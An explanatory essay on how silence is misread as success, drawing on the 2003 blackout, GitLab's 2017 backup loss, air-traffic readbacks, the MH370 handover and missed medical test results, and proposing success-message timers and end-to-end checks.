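NERC did not count the failure of the alarm processor as a cause of the blackout. It looked for causes in the decisions of people and organisations, such as FirstEnergy's failure to have any check on the processor. It also counted something as a cause only if the blackout would not have happened without it.

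Overgrown trees were one cause of the blackout. All three lines that failed between 15:05 and 15:41 hit trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall, and the Chamberlin–Harding line was carrying only 44% of its rated load when it failed. FirstEnergy's operators also did not use contingency analysis, a calculation of whether the grid could survive the loss of one more line or power plant. The analysis would have alerted them to the danger after the first line tripped.

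The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided an independent check, but its main tool for assessing the grid had also stopped running unnoticed. The tool normally ran every five minutes. An analyst turned off the automatic schedule to fix a problem, forgot to turn it back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered this at about 14:40, but missing data then kept the tool from working for most of another hour. MISO also lacked an effective procedure for dealing with problems near its boundary with PJM, the neighbouring coordinator.

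It is hard to know whether working alarms would have prevented the blackout. If operators had learned of the first failure at 15:05, they would have had about 40 minutes before the situation became critical. By 15:46, NERC concluded, the only practical remedy was to cut off at least 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. An investigator named Silverstein said in the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* that disconnecting that much demand would have kept the blackout local. But FirstEnergy had not given its operators the means to do so within minutes, so they might not have been able to use the extra time.

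### GitLab's missing backups

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and manage software projects. On 31 January 2017, heavy traffic caused its standby database to fall behind the main one, and engineers set out to rebuild the standby. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) gives the company's own account.

To rebuild the copy, an engineer emptied the data directory on the standby server and started a copying program. After some early connection errors, the program printed nothing. It was waiting for the main server to begin sending data, and it normally waits silently, but neither GitLab's instructions nor the official documentation made this clear. An engineer suspected that leftover files were blocking it and went to delete the directory again, but mistakenly ran the deletion on the main server. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but GitLab (2017)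 reported in its first notice of the incident that only about 4.5 of some 300 gigabytes remained.

A GitLab engineer wrongly assumed that a command had failed because it printed nothing. A message such as "waiting for the main server" might have saved the database. GitLab then discovered that it had also wrongly assumed its backups were working because it had received no warnings.

A daily backup should have limited the damage. A program called pg_dump was supposed to copy the database to Amazon's storage service, but staff found no backups there. The backup job used version 9.2 of pg_dump, which stopped with an error because the database ran on version 9.6. GitLab's software chose the version by looking for the database's files, and it defaulted to 9.2 because the backup ran on a different server that had none. The system also deleted old backups automatically, so it presumably removed the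 last good ones while no new ones arrived.

The scheduler sent an email whenever the backup job ended in an error. But GitLab used DMARC, a standard that helps mail servers reject messages with a forged sender, and had not set it up for these emails. The receiving server rejected them, so nobody at GitLab saw them. Of the four links a failure signal depends on, detecting the error and writing the report worked, but delivery failed.

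GitLab had other ways to copy its data, including snapshots of whole disks. It had not enabled these snapshots for its database servers, partly because it wrongly assumed that its existing backups were sufficient. Nobody tested the backups regularly because nobody was responsible for doing so.

GitLab lost less data than it might have because an engineer happened to have copied the database by hand about six hours before the accident, for an unrelated test. The most recent automatic copy of that kind was almost 24 hours old. GitLab restored the site from the newer copy, but slow disks made the transfer take about 18 hours. The company estimated that it permanently lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The code was stored separately and survived.

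Afterwards GitLab began making hourly copies and set up a public dashboard for its backups. It also planned to test restoring them automatically and to make someone responsible for the safety of its data. When it published the postmortem, the latest pg_dump backup was three days old, because GitLab had suspended the job while it rebuilt its standby servers. No job had failed, so an email alert triggered only by failure would not have been sent, but anyone who checked the age of the latest backup could see the gap.

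### Alerts for a missing success message

The people relying on the warnings at FirstEnergy and GitLab received none, but for different reasons. FirstEnergy's alarm processor had failed, so there were no alarms for a better email system to deliver. At GitLab, pg_dump detected an error but the emails reporting it did not get through, so better error detection would not have helped.

Having the job report each success to a monitor on separate equipment covers both faults. The monitor restarts a timer when each message arrives and alerts someone if the timer runs out. Engineers often call this a dead man's switch, after the control that stops a train when the driver lets go. Unlike a plain heartbeat, the message is one the job sends only after it has done a piece of work.

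For a daily backup, GitLab could have set a timer to send an alert if 26 hours passed without a success message. The first failed backup would then have triggered an alert about two hours after its success message was due. The success messages could even have used the same faulty email system, since a rejected message would also have let the timer run out. The alert itself would have needed another channel, such as telephone.

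FirstEnergy could have fed its alarm processor a false reading from an imaginary power line every five minutes. A separate device would have sounded a buzzer if the resulting alarm didn't arrive within a minute. After the stall at 14:14, the buzzer would have gone off by about 14:20, 45 minutes before the Chamberlin–Harding line tripped. The operators would not have had to notice that the usual alarms were missing, which is easy to overlook on a busy afternoon.

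The method relies on the success message being accurate, but a backup job could upload an empty file and still report success. It would be safer to send the message only after an end-to-end check, such as restoring the backup on a spare machine and reading some recent records from it. GitLab's planned restoration tests come close to this.

The monitor can fail too, and when it does, it sends no alerts, just as when the backups are working. If backups fail on 1% of nights and the monitor is down on 1% of nights, both will fail on only one night in 10,000, provided the failures are independent. They won't be if the monitor shares a power supply, a network connection or an expired password with the backup job. The simplest test is to withhold a success message every month or so and see whether the alert arrives.

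## Uncorrected readbacks and a missed handover in air traffic control

An air traffic controller gives pilots instructions by radio, such as a height to climb to or a new frequency to use. To catch mishearing, the pilot repeats each instruction (the readback) and the controller compares it with the original, a procedure hospitals have since copied. The controller corrects a wrong readback. If the readback is right, the controller need not reply and often goes straight on to the next aircraft.

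The readback loop ends with a negative acknowledgement, as in network protocols where the receiver reports only missing packets. A pilot who hears nothing after a readback can't tell whether the controller heard it and agreed, heard it and overlooked a mistake, or never heard it.

Controllers do not extend the same trust to pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control, states in *Pilot Responsibility for Compliance With Air Traffic Control Clearances and Instructions* (1999) that a controller does not presume that a pilot has received an instruction until the pilot acknowledges it.

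A pilot who is uncertain about an instruction must ask for clarification, and the controller must reply. If no reply comes, the pilot must keep asking. This rule doesn't help a pilot who misunderstands an instruction without realizing it.

### Captain Merrell's climb

In *Garvey v. National Transportation Safety Board* (1999), the D.C. Circuit, a US federal appeals court, considered how far a pilot can rely on a controller's silence. On 19 June 1994, Richard Merrell was the captain of Northwest Flight 1024, which had just taken off in the Los Angeles area. A controller told him to climb to 17,000 feet, and he read this back correctly. About a minute later, the controller told another aircraft, American Flight 94, to climb to 23,000 feet. Merrell thought the instruction was for him and read it back at the same moment as the pilot of Flight 94.

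The radio system could handle only one transmission at a time on each frequency. When two overlap, the controller usually hears a loud buzz or a fragment of the blocked message, but these two readbacks apparently coincided so exactly that the controller heard no sign of Merrell's. The exchange seemed complete to the controller, who had heard the right aircraft repeat the right height, and to Merrell, who had read back an instruction without being corrected.

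Merrell climbed past 17,000 feet. The controller noticed and told him to return, but he reached 18,200 feet before he could comply, and lost the standard separation between commercial flights. The controller caught the error by watching what the aircraft did. This is a kind of end-to-end check, but it can find a mistake only after the pilot has begun to act on it.

### Who was responsible

In 1995 the FAA charged Merrell with flying contrary to an instruction and with following one meant for another aircraft. It waived any penalty because he had promptly reported the incident to a safety programme, so the only dispute was whether he had broken the rules. A judge found that he had. Merrell appealed to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which rules on such cases, arguing that controllers have to correct wrong readbacks, so a pilot can reasonably take their silence as confirmation.

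The NTSB accepted this and dismissed the case. It found no evidence that Merrell had been careless, since a person can mishear something while paying attention. He had also read the instruction back in full, so the controller could have corrected him if the other transmission had not blocked his. The NTSB reasoned that no regulation can eliminate all human mistakes. It therefore would not sanction pilots who misheard an instruction, took every prudent step to expose the mistake and heard no correction, unless someone showed that they had been careless.

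The FAA wanted the opposite presumption. If the instruction was clear and the pilot could not explain the error, the agency would assume the pilot had not been listening closely enough. A radio failure or a confusing instruction would count as an explanation, but "I misheard" would not. Otherwise, the FAA argued, any pilot could escape responsibility by claiming to have misheard.

On 1 April 1999, while the case was before the court, the FAA published the same position as an interpretive rule. Under the rule, a readback is an additional check that cannot replace careful listening, and giving one "does not shift full responsibility to air traffic control". If a controller should reasonably have corrected a wrong readback and did not, the agency may reduce the pilot's penalty, but the violation stands.

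The D.C. Circuit ruled for the FAA on a narrow ground. By law, the NTSB must follow the FAA's interpretation of FAA regulations unless that interpretation is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. The NTSB had refused to do so because the FAA had no written guidance, but the court held that an agency may set out an interpretation through its lawyers' arguments. The court called the FAA's policy harsh but rational, and compared Merrell to a driver who runs a red light and says he did not see it. It also said it could not call the NTSB's more lenient approach unreasonable.

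The court therefore decided whose interpretation counts, but not which one makes flying safer. It said that a readback to air traffic control (ATC) often helps, but that "there is no guarantee that ATC's silence means it has received" the message.

The NTSB (2000) withdrew its earlier decisions the following January. Its vice chairman, Francis, agreed reluctantly because he was concerned that the outcome would reduce communication between pilots and controllers and make aviation less safe.

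### How often controllers miss a wrong readback

The Volpe Center, a research centre of the US Department of Transportation, has measured both kinds of error by having former controllers and pilots go through recordings of ordinary radio traffic. *An Analysis of En Route Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1993) covered aircraft flying between airports. *An Analysis of Tower (Local) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, 1994) covered take-offs and landings. *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Cardosi, Brett and Han, 1996) covered approach control, which handles aircraft arriving at and leaving busy airports. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications from Kansas City Air Route Traffic Control* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) examined ten hours of tape from June 2016.

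| Study | Type of control | Hours of tape | Instructions | Wrong readbacks | Missed by the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardosi, 1993 | En route | 47 | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Cardosi, 1994 | Tower | about 48 | 8,444 | 19 | 7 (37%) |
| Cardosi and colleagues, 1996 | Approach | 48 | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| Lennertz and colleagues, 2017 | En route | 10 | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

Overall, pilots read back about 0.6% of instructions wrongly, and controllers missed about a third of those errors. That leaves roughly one instruction in 500 with a mistake that neither side caught during the exchange. The differences between the percentages in the last column mean less than they seem to because the counts are so small. For example, three misses out of 27 is compatible with a true rate from about 2% to 29%.

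The approach-control figures show how much a pilot can infer from silence. About 1% of readbacks there were wrong, and controllers let 40% of the wrong ones pass. If controllers never "correct" a readback that was right, the chance that an uncorrected readback is wrong is:

P(wrong | no correction) = (0.01 × 0.40) / (0.01 × 0.40 + 0.99) ≈ 0.4%

The controller's silence reduces the chance of an error from one in 100 to about one in 250. That reduction is useful, but most of the pilot's confidence should still come from having heard the instruction properly.

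The true value of silence is probably somewhat lower. A readback that another transmission blocks completely, as in Merrell's case, may leave no trace on the tape for researchers to count. Pilots also don't always give the controller something to check. In approach control, they answered 60% of instructions with a full readback, 26% with a partial one, and 5% with only an acknowledgement such as "roger", which doesn't show what the pilot heard.

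Even a correct readback doesn't guarantee a correct action. On one of the approach tapes, a pilot repeated a new frequency correctly, dialled a different one and had to call back to ask for it again.

Cardosi and colleagues found that controllers missed 16 of 29 wrong headings (the direction in which to fly) but only three of 14 wrong altitudes. The researchers suggest that controllers may catch altitudes and frequencies more easily because they routinely assign the same ones. Instructions with four or more pieces of information accounted for 26% of readbacks but 51% of the errors.

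The overall error rate depends heavily on what researchers count. Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix (2009), in *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity on En Route Pilot*, analysed 51 hours of busy en route traffic from 2006 and classed about 71% of pilots' responses as faulty. Nearly all of the faulty responses only left something out. About 4% of responses contained a wrong or transposed item. That is several times the Volpe figure, but the two groups used different scoring rules and traffic samples. An omission can be harmless, but the controller cannot check the part the pilot left out.

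### Pilots who read back a guess

Recordings show how often errors occur but little about what pilots were thinking. *Human Factors in Aviation Operations* (Monan, 1988) is more useful for that. Monan, a former airline captain, studied 417 incidents from the early 1980s in which someone had misheard or mishandled the numbers in an instruction. Pilots and controllers had described them to a NASA reporting system. In 148 of the incidents, aircraft came unacceptably close to each other.

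Nearly all the pilots' reports showed complete trust in the controller's silence. "I read back, they didn't say anything so I descended," one wrote. The pilots' most common question was why the controller had not caught their mistake.

Some crews who weren't sure what the controller had said discussed it among themselves, read back their best guess and took the lack of a correction as confirmation. One crew thought it was too early for a descent to 6,000 feet but went down anyway because the controller had not contradicted them. Another read back a descent to 7,000 feet and had to level off at 11,000 to clear some mountains. The captain then questioned the controller, who said the assigned altitude had been 12,000.

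This misuses the loop. A check that catches 60% of errors is a good backup for a pilot who is almost certain of the instruction, but not for one who is guessing. Suppose a crew has a 30% chance of being wrong. If they read back their guess and hear nothing, they still have about a 15% chance of being wrong (0.30 × 0.40 / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70)). If they ask instead, the controller has to reply. Cardosi advised pilots to ask directly rather than "play the odds".

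Controllers often did not know they had missed anything until investigators played back the tapes. Pilots complained that controllers began talking to the next aircraft as soon as they had given an instruction. Monan also reported that no written regulation then required controllers to listen to readbacks. The 1993 edition of the controllers' handbook, which the court cited in Merrell's case, did require them to make sure readbacks were correct.

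Monan's reports can't show how common any of this was, because people report exchanges that went wrong and not the far larger number that went right. *An Analysis of Tower (Ground) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, another of the Volpe studies, calls such reports a biased sample for this reason. Monan's reports do show that pilots acted on silence as Merrell described, and that he was not unusual.

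They also give some support to the FAA's concern about relying on controllers. If pilots read back 1% of instructions wrongly and controllers miss 40% of those errors, 0.4% of instructions go wrong. If trust in the controller made pilots listen less carefully, so that they read back 2.5% wrongly, 1% of instructions would go wrong, the same as if pilots had listened carefully and no controller had checked. Francis worried instead that pilots who got no credit for reading back would say less.

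Later recordings don't clearly support either side. In a 2006 study of approach control, Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix found that full readbacks had risen from 60% in the 1996 study to more than 82% in 2004, so pilots did not fall silent after the ruling. But en route pilots' error rate was almost the same in 2016 (0.77% of instructions) as in the 1993 study (0.76%), so there is no sign that strict liability made them listen better. Many other things changed over those years, and the 2016 figure is based on nine errors.

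### Why controllers don't confirm every readback

A controller could answer every correct readback with "readback correct" and the flight's call sign. Merrell would then probably have heard the controller confirm 23,000 feet to American Flight 94, which would have given him a second chance to realise that the instruction was not for him.

An extra confirmation for every instruction would take up radio time. In the ten hours of tape that Lennertz and colleagues studied, someone was speaking 35% of the time on average and 64% in the busiest hour. If each of the 1,169 instructions had needed a further two-second confirmation, the average would have risen to about 42%. The busiest hour would have reached about 75%, assuming that its share of the instructions matched its share of the talking. Pilots would have had more trouble getting through, and more transmissions would have overlapped, as almost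 2% already did. The FAA makes a similar objection to full readbacks themselves, which it says can do harm when a frequency is crowded.

Confirmations would also do nothing about the 44 errors that controllers missed in the Volpe studies, because a controller who thinks a wrong readback is right would confirm it. Confirmations protect against a readback that never arrived, as in Merrell's case, but the tapes suggest that controllers also regularly hear a readback and overlook the error.

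Text messages avoid some of these problems. With data link, which the FAA planned to introduce for en route traffic from 2019, the controller sends an instruction to one aircraft's screen. Other pilots don't receive it, so they can't mistake it for their own, and nobody can block it by talking at the same time. The crew can also reread it. But the controller can still make a mistake in the instruction, or the crew can misread it.

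### Silent handovers

When an aircraft crosses from one controller's area into the next, the first controller tells the pilot which frequency to change to. The pilot reads it back, switches and calls the second controller, who answers. The call is a report of success, because it shows the second controller that the pilot has switched to the right frequency.

These handovers take up a lot of the available time. In the 2016 recordings, frequency changes made up half of all instructions, and eight of the nine wrong readbacks involved a frequency. With data link, a controller can tell a pilot to "monitor" the new frequency. The pilot confirms this on the screen and switches without speaking. Lennertz and colleagues report a concern that this could lead to more lost contact, since the controller hears nothing whether or not the pilot has switched correctly. They add that controllers in parts of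 New Zealand, Australia and Canada have used silent check-ins successfully for many years.

Contact is sometimes lost with the spoken procedure too. An earlier Volpe analysis, summarised by Lennertz and colleagues, covered 1,315 official reports of lost contact over the United States. Controllers were out of touch with commercial aircraft for 16 minutes on average. In a separate set of pilots' reports, contact was usually lost because the crew was on the wrong frequency. A controller whose next aircraft hasn't called therefore has some reason to expect a harmless explanation, which makes it tempting to wait.

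### The handover of flight MH370

The first controller normally cannot hear whether the pilot has called the second one. Control centres in different countries deal with this by agreement. Malaysia's official safety investigation report (2018) on the loss of Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 describes the agreement between the centres in Kuala Lumpur and Ho Chi Minh City. The receiving centre had to notify the transferring centre if it had not made two-way contact with an aircraft within five minutes of its estimated time at the transfer point. If Kuala Lumpur heard nothing from Ho Chi Minh City, it could assume that the flight had called in.

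MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing early on 8 March 2014 with 239 people on board. The times below are Malaysian.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 01:19 | Kuala Lumpur tells the flight to contact Ho Chi Minh; the pilot says good night without reading back the frequency |
| 01:21 | The flight's symbol disappears from Kuala Lumpur's radar display |
| 01:22 | Estimated time at the transfer point |
| 01:27 | Deadline for Ho Chi Minh to report that it has no contact |
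| 01:39 | Ho Chi Minh asks Kuala Lumpur where the flight is |

Ho Chi Minh's query came 17 minutes after the estimated transfer and 12 minutes after the deadline. Until then, Kuala Lumpur had heard nothing, just as it would have after a normal handover. The agreement included a timeout, but only the receiving centre had to act on it, so it failed when Ho Chi Minh missed the deadline. If Ho Chi Minh had also had to confirm each aircraft's arrival, the missing confirmation would have given Kuala Lumpur its own reason to start asking at 01:27.

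The late query accounts for only a small part of the delay in starting a search. After 01:39, the airline's operations centre told controllers that the aircraft was in Cambodian airspace. Its information came from software that projected the flight's position along a route, and the airline took about an hour and a half to tell controllers that the projection did not reliably show where the aircraft was. Kuala Lumpur did not activate its rescue coordination centre until about 05:30.

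None of this explains why the aircraft disappeared, and the investigators could not determine the cause. The aircraft had dropped off the radar display before Ho Chi Minh was due to hear from it, and by 01:27 it had already turned back towards Malaysia. A query made on time could not have prevented the turn, but it might have helped people find the aircraft. Military radar recorded the flight until 02:22, so civil controllers would have had 55 minutes instead of 43 to ask whether the military could see it.

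## Medical test results and "no news is good news"

Doctors often tell patients that they will hear about a test only if the result is abnormal. Silence may then mean a normal result, a lost result or a test that nobody carried out. The controllers in Kuala Lumpur were in a similar position, but they had at least agreed on a deadline. A patient who doesn't know how long a result should take can't tell when the silence has lasted too long.

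### Where a result can get lost

*Patient Safety Alert* (2013), from AMC PSO, a safety organisation for US academic medical centres, divides a test into nine steps, from the doctor's order to the patient's follow-up care. More than 90% of mistakes in hospital testing happen before or after the laboratory work. The table groups the steps into five stages, and in every case it lists, the patient hears nothing.

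| Stage | How an abnormal result can be lost |
|---|---|
| Sample or scan | Nobody takes the sample, or the patient never has the scan |
| Laboratory | The laboratory does not mark the result as abnormal |
| Return | The report goes to the wrong team, or nobody sees it arrive |
| Review | A clinician files the result as normal, or reads it and does not act |
| Notification | Nobody contacts the patient, or the message goes to an old address |

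Some European emergency departments routinely test patients for blood-borne viruses, and most of these programmes report only positive results. *Blood-borne virus testing in European emergency departments* (2025) notes that when staff forget to take the extra sample, the laboratory has nothing to test and the patient assumes the result was negative. The paper makes no recommendation on this risk and leaves each hospital to weigh it against the benefits of testing.

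*No News May Not Be Good News* (Carlton Moore, 2012) describes an urgent test result that reached a clinic but went unseen for two days. A ten-year-old girl had lost 15 pounds in three months, and her paediatrician ordered blood tests on a Thursday. On Saturday the laboratory faxed the clinic an urgent result showing that her blood sugar was 320 mg/dL, when the normal maximum is 125. The doctor covering the weekend never saw the fax. The girl's mother, a nurse, telephoned on Monday morning, and the paediatrician found the result near the end of that day. By then the girl's blood sugar was 450 and she had early signs of a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but she recovered.

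Sending more copies does not always help. *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings* (2019), a report by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch, describes a 76-year-old woman who had a chest X-ray in an emergency department, was treated for a heart attack and went home. The X-ray report, which identified a possible lung cancer, was finished 12 days after the X-ray and went to the emergency department, where she was no longer a patient. The hospital also sent her heart specialists a letter and an email, and sent a copy of the letter to her family doctor. Neither letter arrived. The email did, but nobody acted on it. Her family doctor found the report three months later, when she came in with weight loss and a cough. She later died.

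About 40% of patients leave hospital with at least one test result pending, according to *Variation in the Management of Test Results after Hospital Discharge* (2026). The paper describes a child whose discharging team did not know about a pending urine test. The test found bacteria, nobody followed it up, and the child returned days later needing intensive care. Staff at that hospital took 8.4 days on average to mark a result as dealt with, and departmental averages ranged from 0.4 to 44 days.

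### A missing flag treated as a normal result

Stephen Rhodes, a delivery driver in the English Midlands, saw his general practitioner (GP) on 13 September 2024 because he was increasingly short of breath. The GP ordered a blood test for NT-proBNP, a marker of heart failure. The result was 3,473, when the normal level for his age was below 400. The laboratory advised the practice to refer him to a specialist within two weeks, but nobody did. Rhodes collapsed while making a delivery in March 2025 and died at 66. The coroner found that neglect had contributed to his death and that he might have survived with earlier treatment (Siddique, 2026, *Stephen Rhodes*).

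His practice, Quarry Bank Medical Centre (2026), explained the error in its reply to the coroner. The laboratory's system flags results outside the normal range, and the practice's software uses the flags to sort incoming results. Doctors review the flagged results and file the rest as normal. The laboratory had not flagged the raised NT-proBNP, so a doctor who had not ordered the test filed it as normal, together with the laboratory's written advice.

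The practice could receive several hundred reports a day, which helps explain why doctors used the filter. But the filter treated any result without a flag as normal, so it could not distinguish a value the laboratory had checked and found normal from one the laboratory had failed to flag.

The laboratory now flags raised NT-proBNP. The practice has also adopted an AI system, MY Bot, to sort its results, but it acknowledged that MY Bot would not have flagged Rhodes's result without the laboratory's flag. Another new alert goes off if a result remains unfiled for 24 hours, but it can't catch a result that a doctor has wrongly filed as normal.

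Other changes do not depend on the laboratory's flag. Doctors must now review any NT-proBNP above 400 on the day it arrives. A doctor who files a colleague's result must also ask that colleague to look at it.

NHS England (2026) told the coroner that laboratory messages mark abnormal results "in most cases". It also warned about software that files normal results automatically. Such software can be safe only if "normal" takes account of the individual patient as well as the laboratory's reference range. Some tools that practices use fall outside NHS England's safety checks.

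### How often patients don't hear

Casalino, Dunham and Chin (2009), in *Frequency of failure to inform patients of clinically significant outpatient test results*, looked for missed notifications in the medical records of 5,434 randomly selected patients aged 50 to 69. They checked results from common blood tests and three kinds of cancer screening. The patients came from 23 US primary care practices, of which 19 were community practices and four belonged to academic medical centres.

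Researchers found 1,889 abnormal results serious enough that nearly any doctor would agree the patient should know. In 135 cases (7.1%), the practice had apparently failed to inform the patient or to record doing so. HealthLeaders Media's *Docs Don't Tell 7% of Patients About Abnormal Tests* (2009) reports that one patient's haemoglobin A1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 18.9%. A level of 6.5% is enough to diagnose diabetes.

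The true rate could be lower, because a doctor may inform a patient and not write it down. The team allowed for this by accepting any of 13 kinds of evidence, such as a note of a telephone call, a referral or a repeat test. According to Science News' *Doctors don’t always relay important test results*, 182 cases at first had no such evidence. The team excluded 20 and wrote to the doctors about the other 162. About half replied, and many said they had informed the patient without recording it. The final count was 135.

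By a rough estimate, undocumented notification could explain a third of the 162 cases. If half of them drew a reply, and the replies account for the fall to 135, then 27 of the 81 answered cases, or a third, were notifications that nobody had recorded. If the same was true of a third of the unanswered cases, there would be about 108 real failures, or 5.7% of abnormal results.

Other features of the study probably made the rate look too low. The team counted a change of medication as evidence that the patient knew the result, though a doctor can change a prescription without explaining why. Only 19 of the 98 community practices the team approached agreed to take part, and practices with poor records had more reason to refuse.

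The rate varied from 0% to 26.2% between practices. Casalino and colleagues scored each practice from 0 to 5 on how far it followed five procedures:

- The practice sends every result to the responsible doctor.
- The doctor signs off on every result.
- The practice informs patients of all results, normal and abnormal.
- The practice documents that it has informed the patient.
- The practice tells patients to call if they have heard nothing after a set time.

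Higher scores were associated with lower failure rates (odds ratio 0.68). If that ratio applies to each extra point, four extra points would multiply the odds of failure by 0.68⁴, or about 0.21, reducing a 20% failure rate to about 5%. *Patients don't hear of abnormal results 7% of time* (O'Reilly, 2009) reports matching failure rates of 5.1% in practices that best followed the procedures and about 20% in those that did not follow them.

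This association does not prove that the procedures prevent failures. Well-organised practices may do many other things better too. Documentation also raises a practice's score and makes the researchers less likely to count a failure, so a practice that wrote more down would look better even if it informed no more patients.

Practices that used only paper records did almost as well as those with fully electronic ones. Four practices used a mixture, and their failure rates were 5.4%, 8.7%, 21.5% and 26.2%. The odds of failure with mixed records were about 2.4 times those with fully electronic ones. But the two worst practices were also large academic centres, according to Highlight Health, so their size or organisation may have been partly responsible.

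Eight practices told patients that "no news is good news". The table uses Bayes' theorem, as with the invoices, to estimate how much three illustrative patients could rely on this message. The estimates assume that the practice never contacts anyone about a normal result.

| Chance of an abnormal result before the test | Chance after silence, average practice (7.1% missed) | Chance after silence, worst practice (26.2% missed) |
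|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 40% | 4.5% | 15% |

For a healthy person having a routine check, silence is fairly good evidence that the result was normal. It is much weaker evidence for someone like Rhodes, whose doctor ordered the test because of symptoms. Patients also rarely know how reliable their own practice is.

### Opened alerts that nobody acted on

Singh, Thomas and colleagues (2009), in *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, expected a good electronic record system to eliminate missed results. They studied a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital in Houston and its five satellite clinics. When a radiologist coded an image as critically abnormal, the system alerted the clinician who had ordered it. Between November 2007 and June 2008, the system sent alerts for 1,196 of 123,638 outpatient imaging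 studies (about 1%).

The team counted an alert as acknowledged if a clinician opened it within two weeks. A reviewer who did not know which alerts clinicians had opened then searched the patients' records for a response, such as a further scan, a referral or a call to the patient. In most cases where the records showed no response, the team telephoned the clinician, so undocumented action also counted.

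| Alert | Number | No timely follow-up within four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 979 (81.9%) | 71 (7.3%) |
| Not opened | 217 (18.1%) | 21 (9.7%) |
| All | 1,196 | 92 (7.7%) |

Results went without follow-up about as often whether or not a clinician had opened the alert. The difference of 2.4 percentage points could easily be due to chance, although the data are also compatible with a benefit of up to about seven points.

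Opening an alert acknowledges receipt, but here it was a poor guide to whether anyone had acted. If the hospital had investigated only unopened alerts, it would have checked 217 cases and found 21 of the 92 failures. Most of the other checks would have been unnecessary, because clinicians could read a report in the patient's record without opening the alert, and colleagues sometimes acted in their place.

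The system's design may have made matters worse. An alert disappeared from the screen once a clinician opened it, so a clinician who opened one between appointments and meant to order a scan later had no reminder. Unopened alerts disappeared after two weeks. Singh and colleagues proposed keeping each alert on the screen until the clinician signed a statement of what they had done.

The missed results were often serious. Within nine months, 26 of the 92 had led to a new diagnosis, including 11 cancers. After the researchers called about a missed result, clinicians took the appropriate action within a week in half the cases.

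When a trainee or a substitute ordered a scan, the system also alerted the patient's regular doctor. The hospital intended this as a safeguard, but after adjustment for other factors, the odds of a missed follow-up were about twice as high when two people were alerted. Seven clinicians told the researchers that following up was someone else's job, much as FirstEnergy's operators had thought the grid trouble was somebody else's problem. The second alert may not be the cause, since it went out in cases where responsibility was already divided, and the unadjusted difference was small (8.7% against 6.6%).

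Speaking to the clinician, which allows them to read the finding back, seemed to work much better than an alert alone. Among patients who did not go into hospital, 1.5% of results lacked timely follow-up when the radiologist also told a clinician in person or by telephone, compared with 11.3% when the radiologist relied on the alert. But radiologists mostly had these conversations about emergencies, which clinicians would probably have treated quickly anyway.

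HSIB likewise concluded that a read receipt is unreliable because the software generates it whenever someone opens a report. It preferred having the clinician deliberately acknowledge the finding in a separate step, but noted that even this does not guarantee action. The end-to-end argument implies checking the patient's record for the referral or scan itself. HSIB thought a system that did this would be best, but said that many hospitals' computers could not support one in the short term.

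### The case for silence

Some doctors limit their workload by contacting patients only about abnormal results. *Untimely follow-up after cervical cancer screening* (2026), based on interviews with clinicians in Flanders, found this particularly common among gynaecologists. A study at a Boston hospital, summarised by AMC PSO, estimated that a full-time primary care doctor reviewed 930 blood test values and 60 pathology or imaging reports a week. Moore cites a survey in which doctors spent more than 70 minutes a day managing test results, and adds that this work is typically unpaid.

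Telling patients about normal results adds to a practice's workload. Phoning 200 patients a week with normal results, at three minutes a call, would take ten hours. But an automatic message takes almost no staff time, so workload is a weaker reason not to notify patients now than when every notification needed a call or a letter.

Another argument for silence is that it spares patients needless worry, since some may find even a harmless deviation from the normal range alarming. But research summarised by AMC PSO suggests that patients want to receive even normal results, and that written notice of an abnormal result can often reduce anxiety.

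Clinicians have a similar complaint about the messages they receive. Moore quotes a doctor who counted 150 alerts on a fairly ordinary day and was interviewed for *Understanding the management of electronic test result notifications in the outpatient setting* (Hysong, Sawhney and colleagues, 2011). At 30 seconds each, reading those alerts would take an hour and a quarter. *Communicating blood test results in primary care*, a 2025 review, also found that clinicians thought they received too many alerts and that systems did not separate urgent ones from the rest. Yet staff also believed that notifications made abnormal results less likely to go unreported.

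This evidence is mostly about clinicians' opinions and doesn't show how many more results they miss for each extra alert. Moore recommends letting clinicians turn off alerts for non-critical events. That would save time, but the Rhodes case shows the danger of relying on a filter when nobody has checked that it recognises every serious result.

### Telling patients more and tracking what is missing

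A GP in the Flemish study told patients about normal smear results too, because a patient who expected to hear only bad news would not notice if the GP forgot to report an abnormal result. The main evidence for telling patients every result is the study by Casalino and colleagues, which combined this policy with four other procedures and so can't show how much it helps by itself.

A promise to report every result works better if it includes a date by which the patient should hear. Casalino advised patients to call if they had heard nothing after two weeks. GPs in *Balancing efficiency and misinterpretation* (2026) said it was important to tell patients, when ordering a test, how, when and from whom they would get the result.

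*When no news is bad news* (Zomerlei, Carraher and Chao, 2021) tested reminders sent to patients through an online portal and in their after-visit summaries. Patients who received the reminders were up to 20 times more likely to ask about their results than patients who did not. The study did not measure how many lost results these questions uncovered.

Asking for a result helps most when nobody has looked at it, as with the ten-year-old girl. It may not help when a doctor has filed the result wrongly. If Rhodes had phoned his practice, a receptionist checking how the doctor had filed the test might have told him it was normal.

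Practices can also search for results that should exist but don't. *Preventing Diagnostic Errors in Ambulatory Care* (Weingart, Yaghi and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that notifies staff of imaging orders that patients have not completed. The tool can detect missing tests that an alert for abnormal results would not, because a test that was never done produces no result.

Software that prompts clinicians does not always improve care. *Future Health Today and patients at risk of undiagnosed cancer* (2025) reports a randomised trial of a follow-up tool in 40 general practices. After a year, 76.0% of patients in practices with the tool had received the recommended follow-up, compared with 70.0% in the others. The estimated effect was 2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.8 to 7.9), so the tool may have had no effect.

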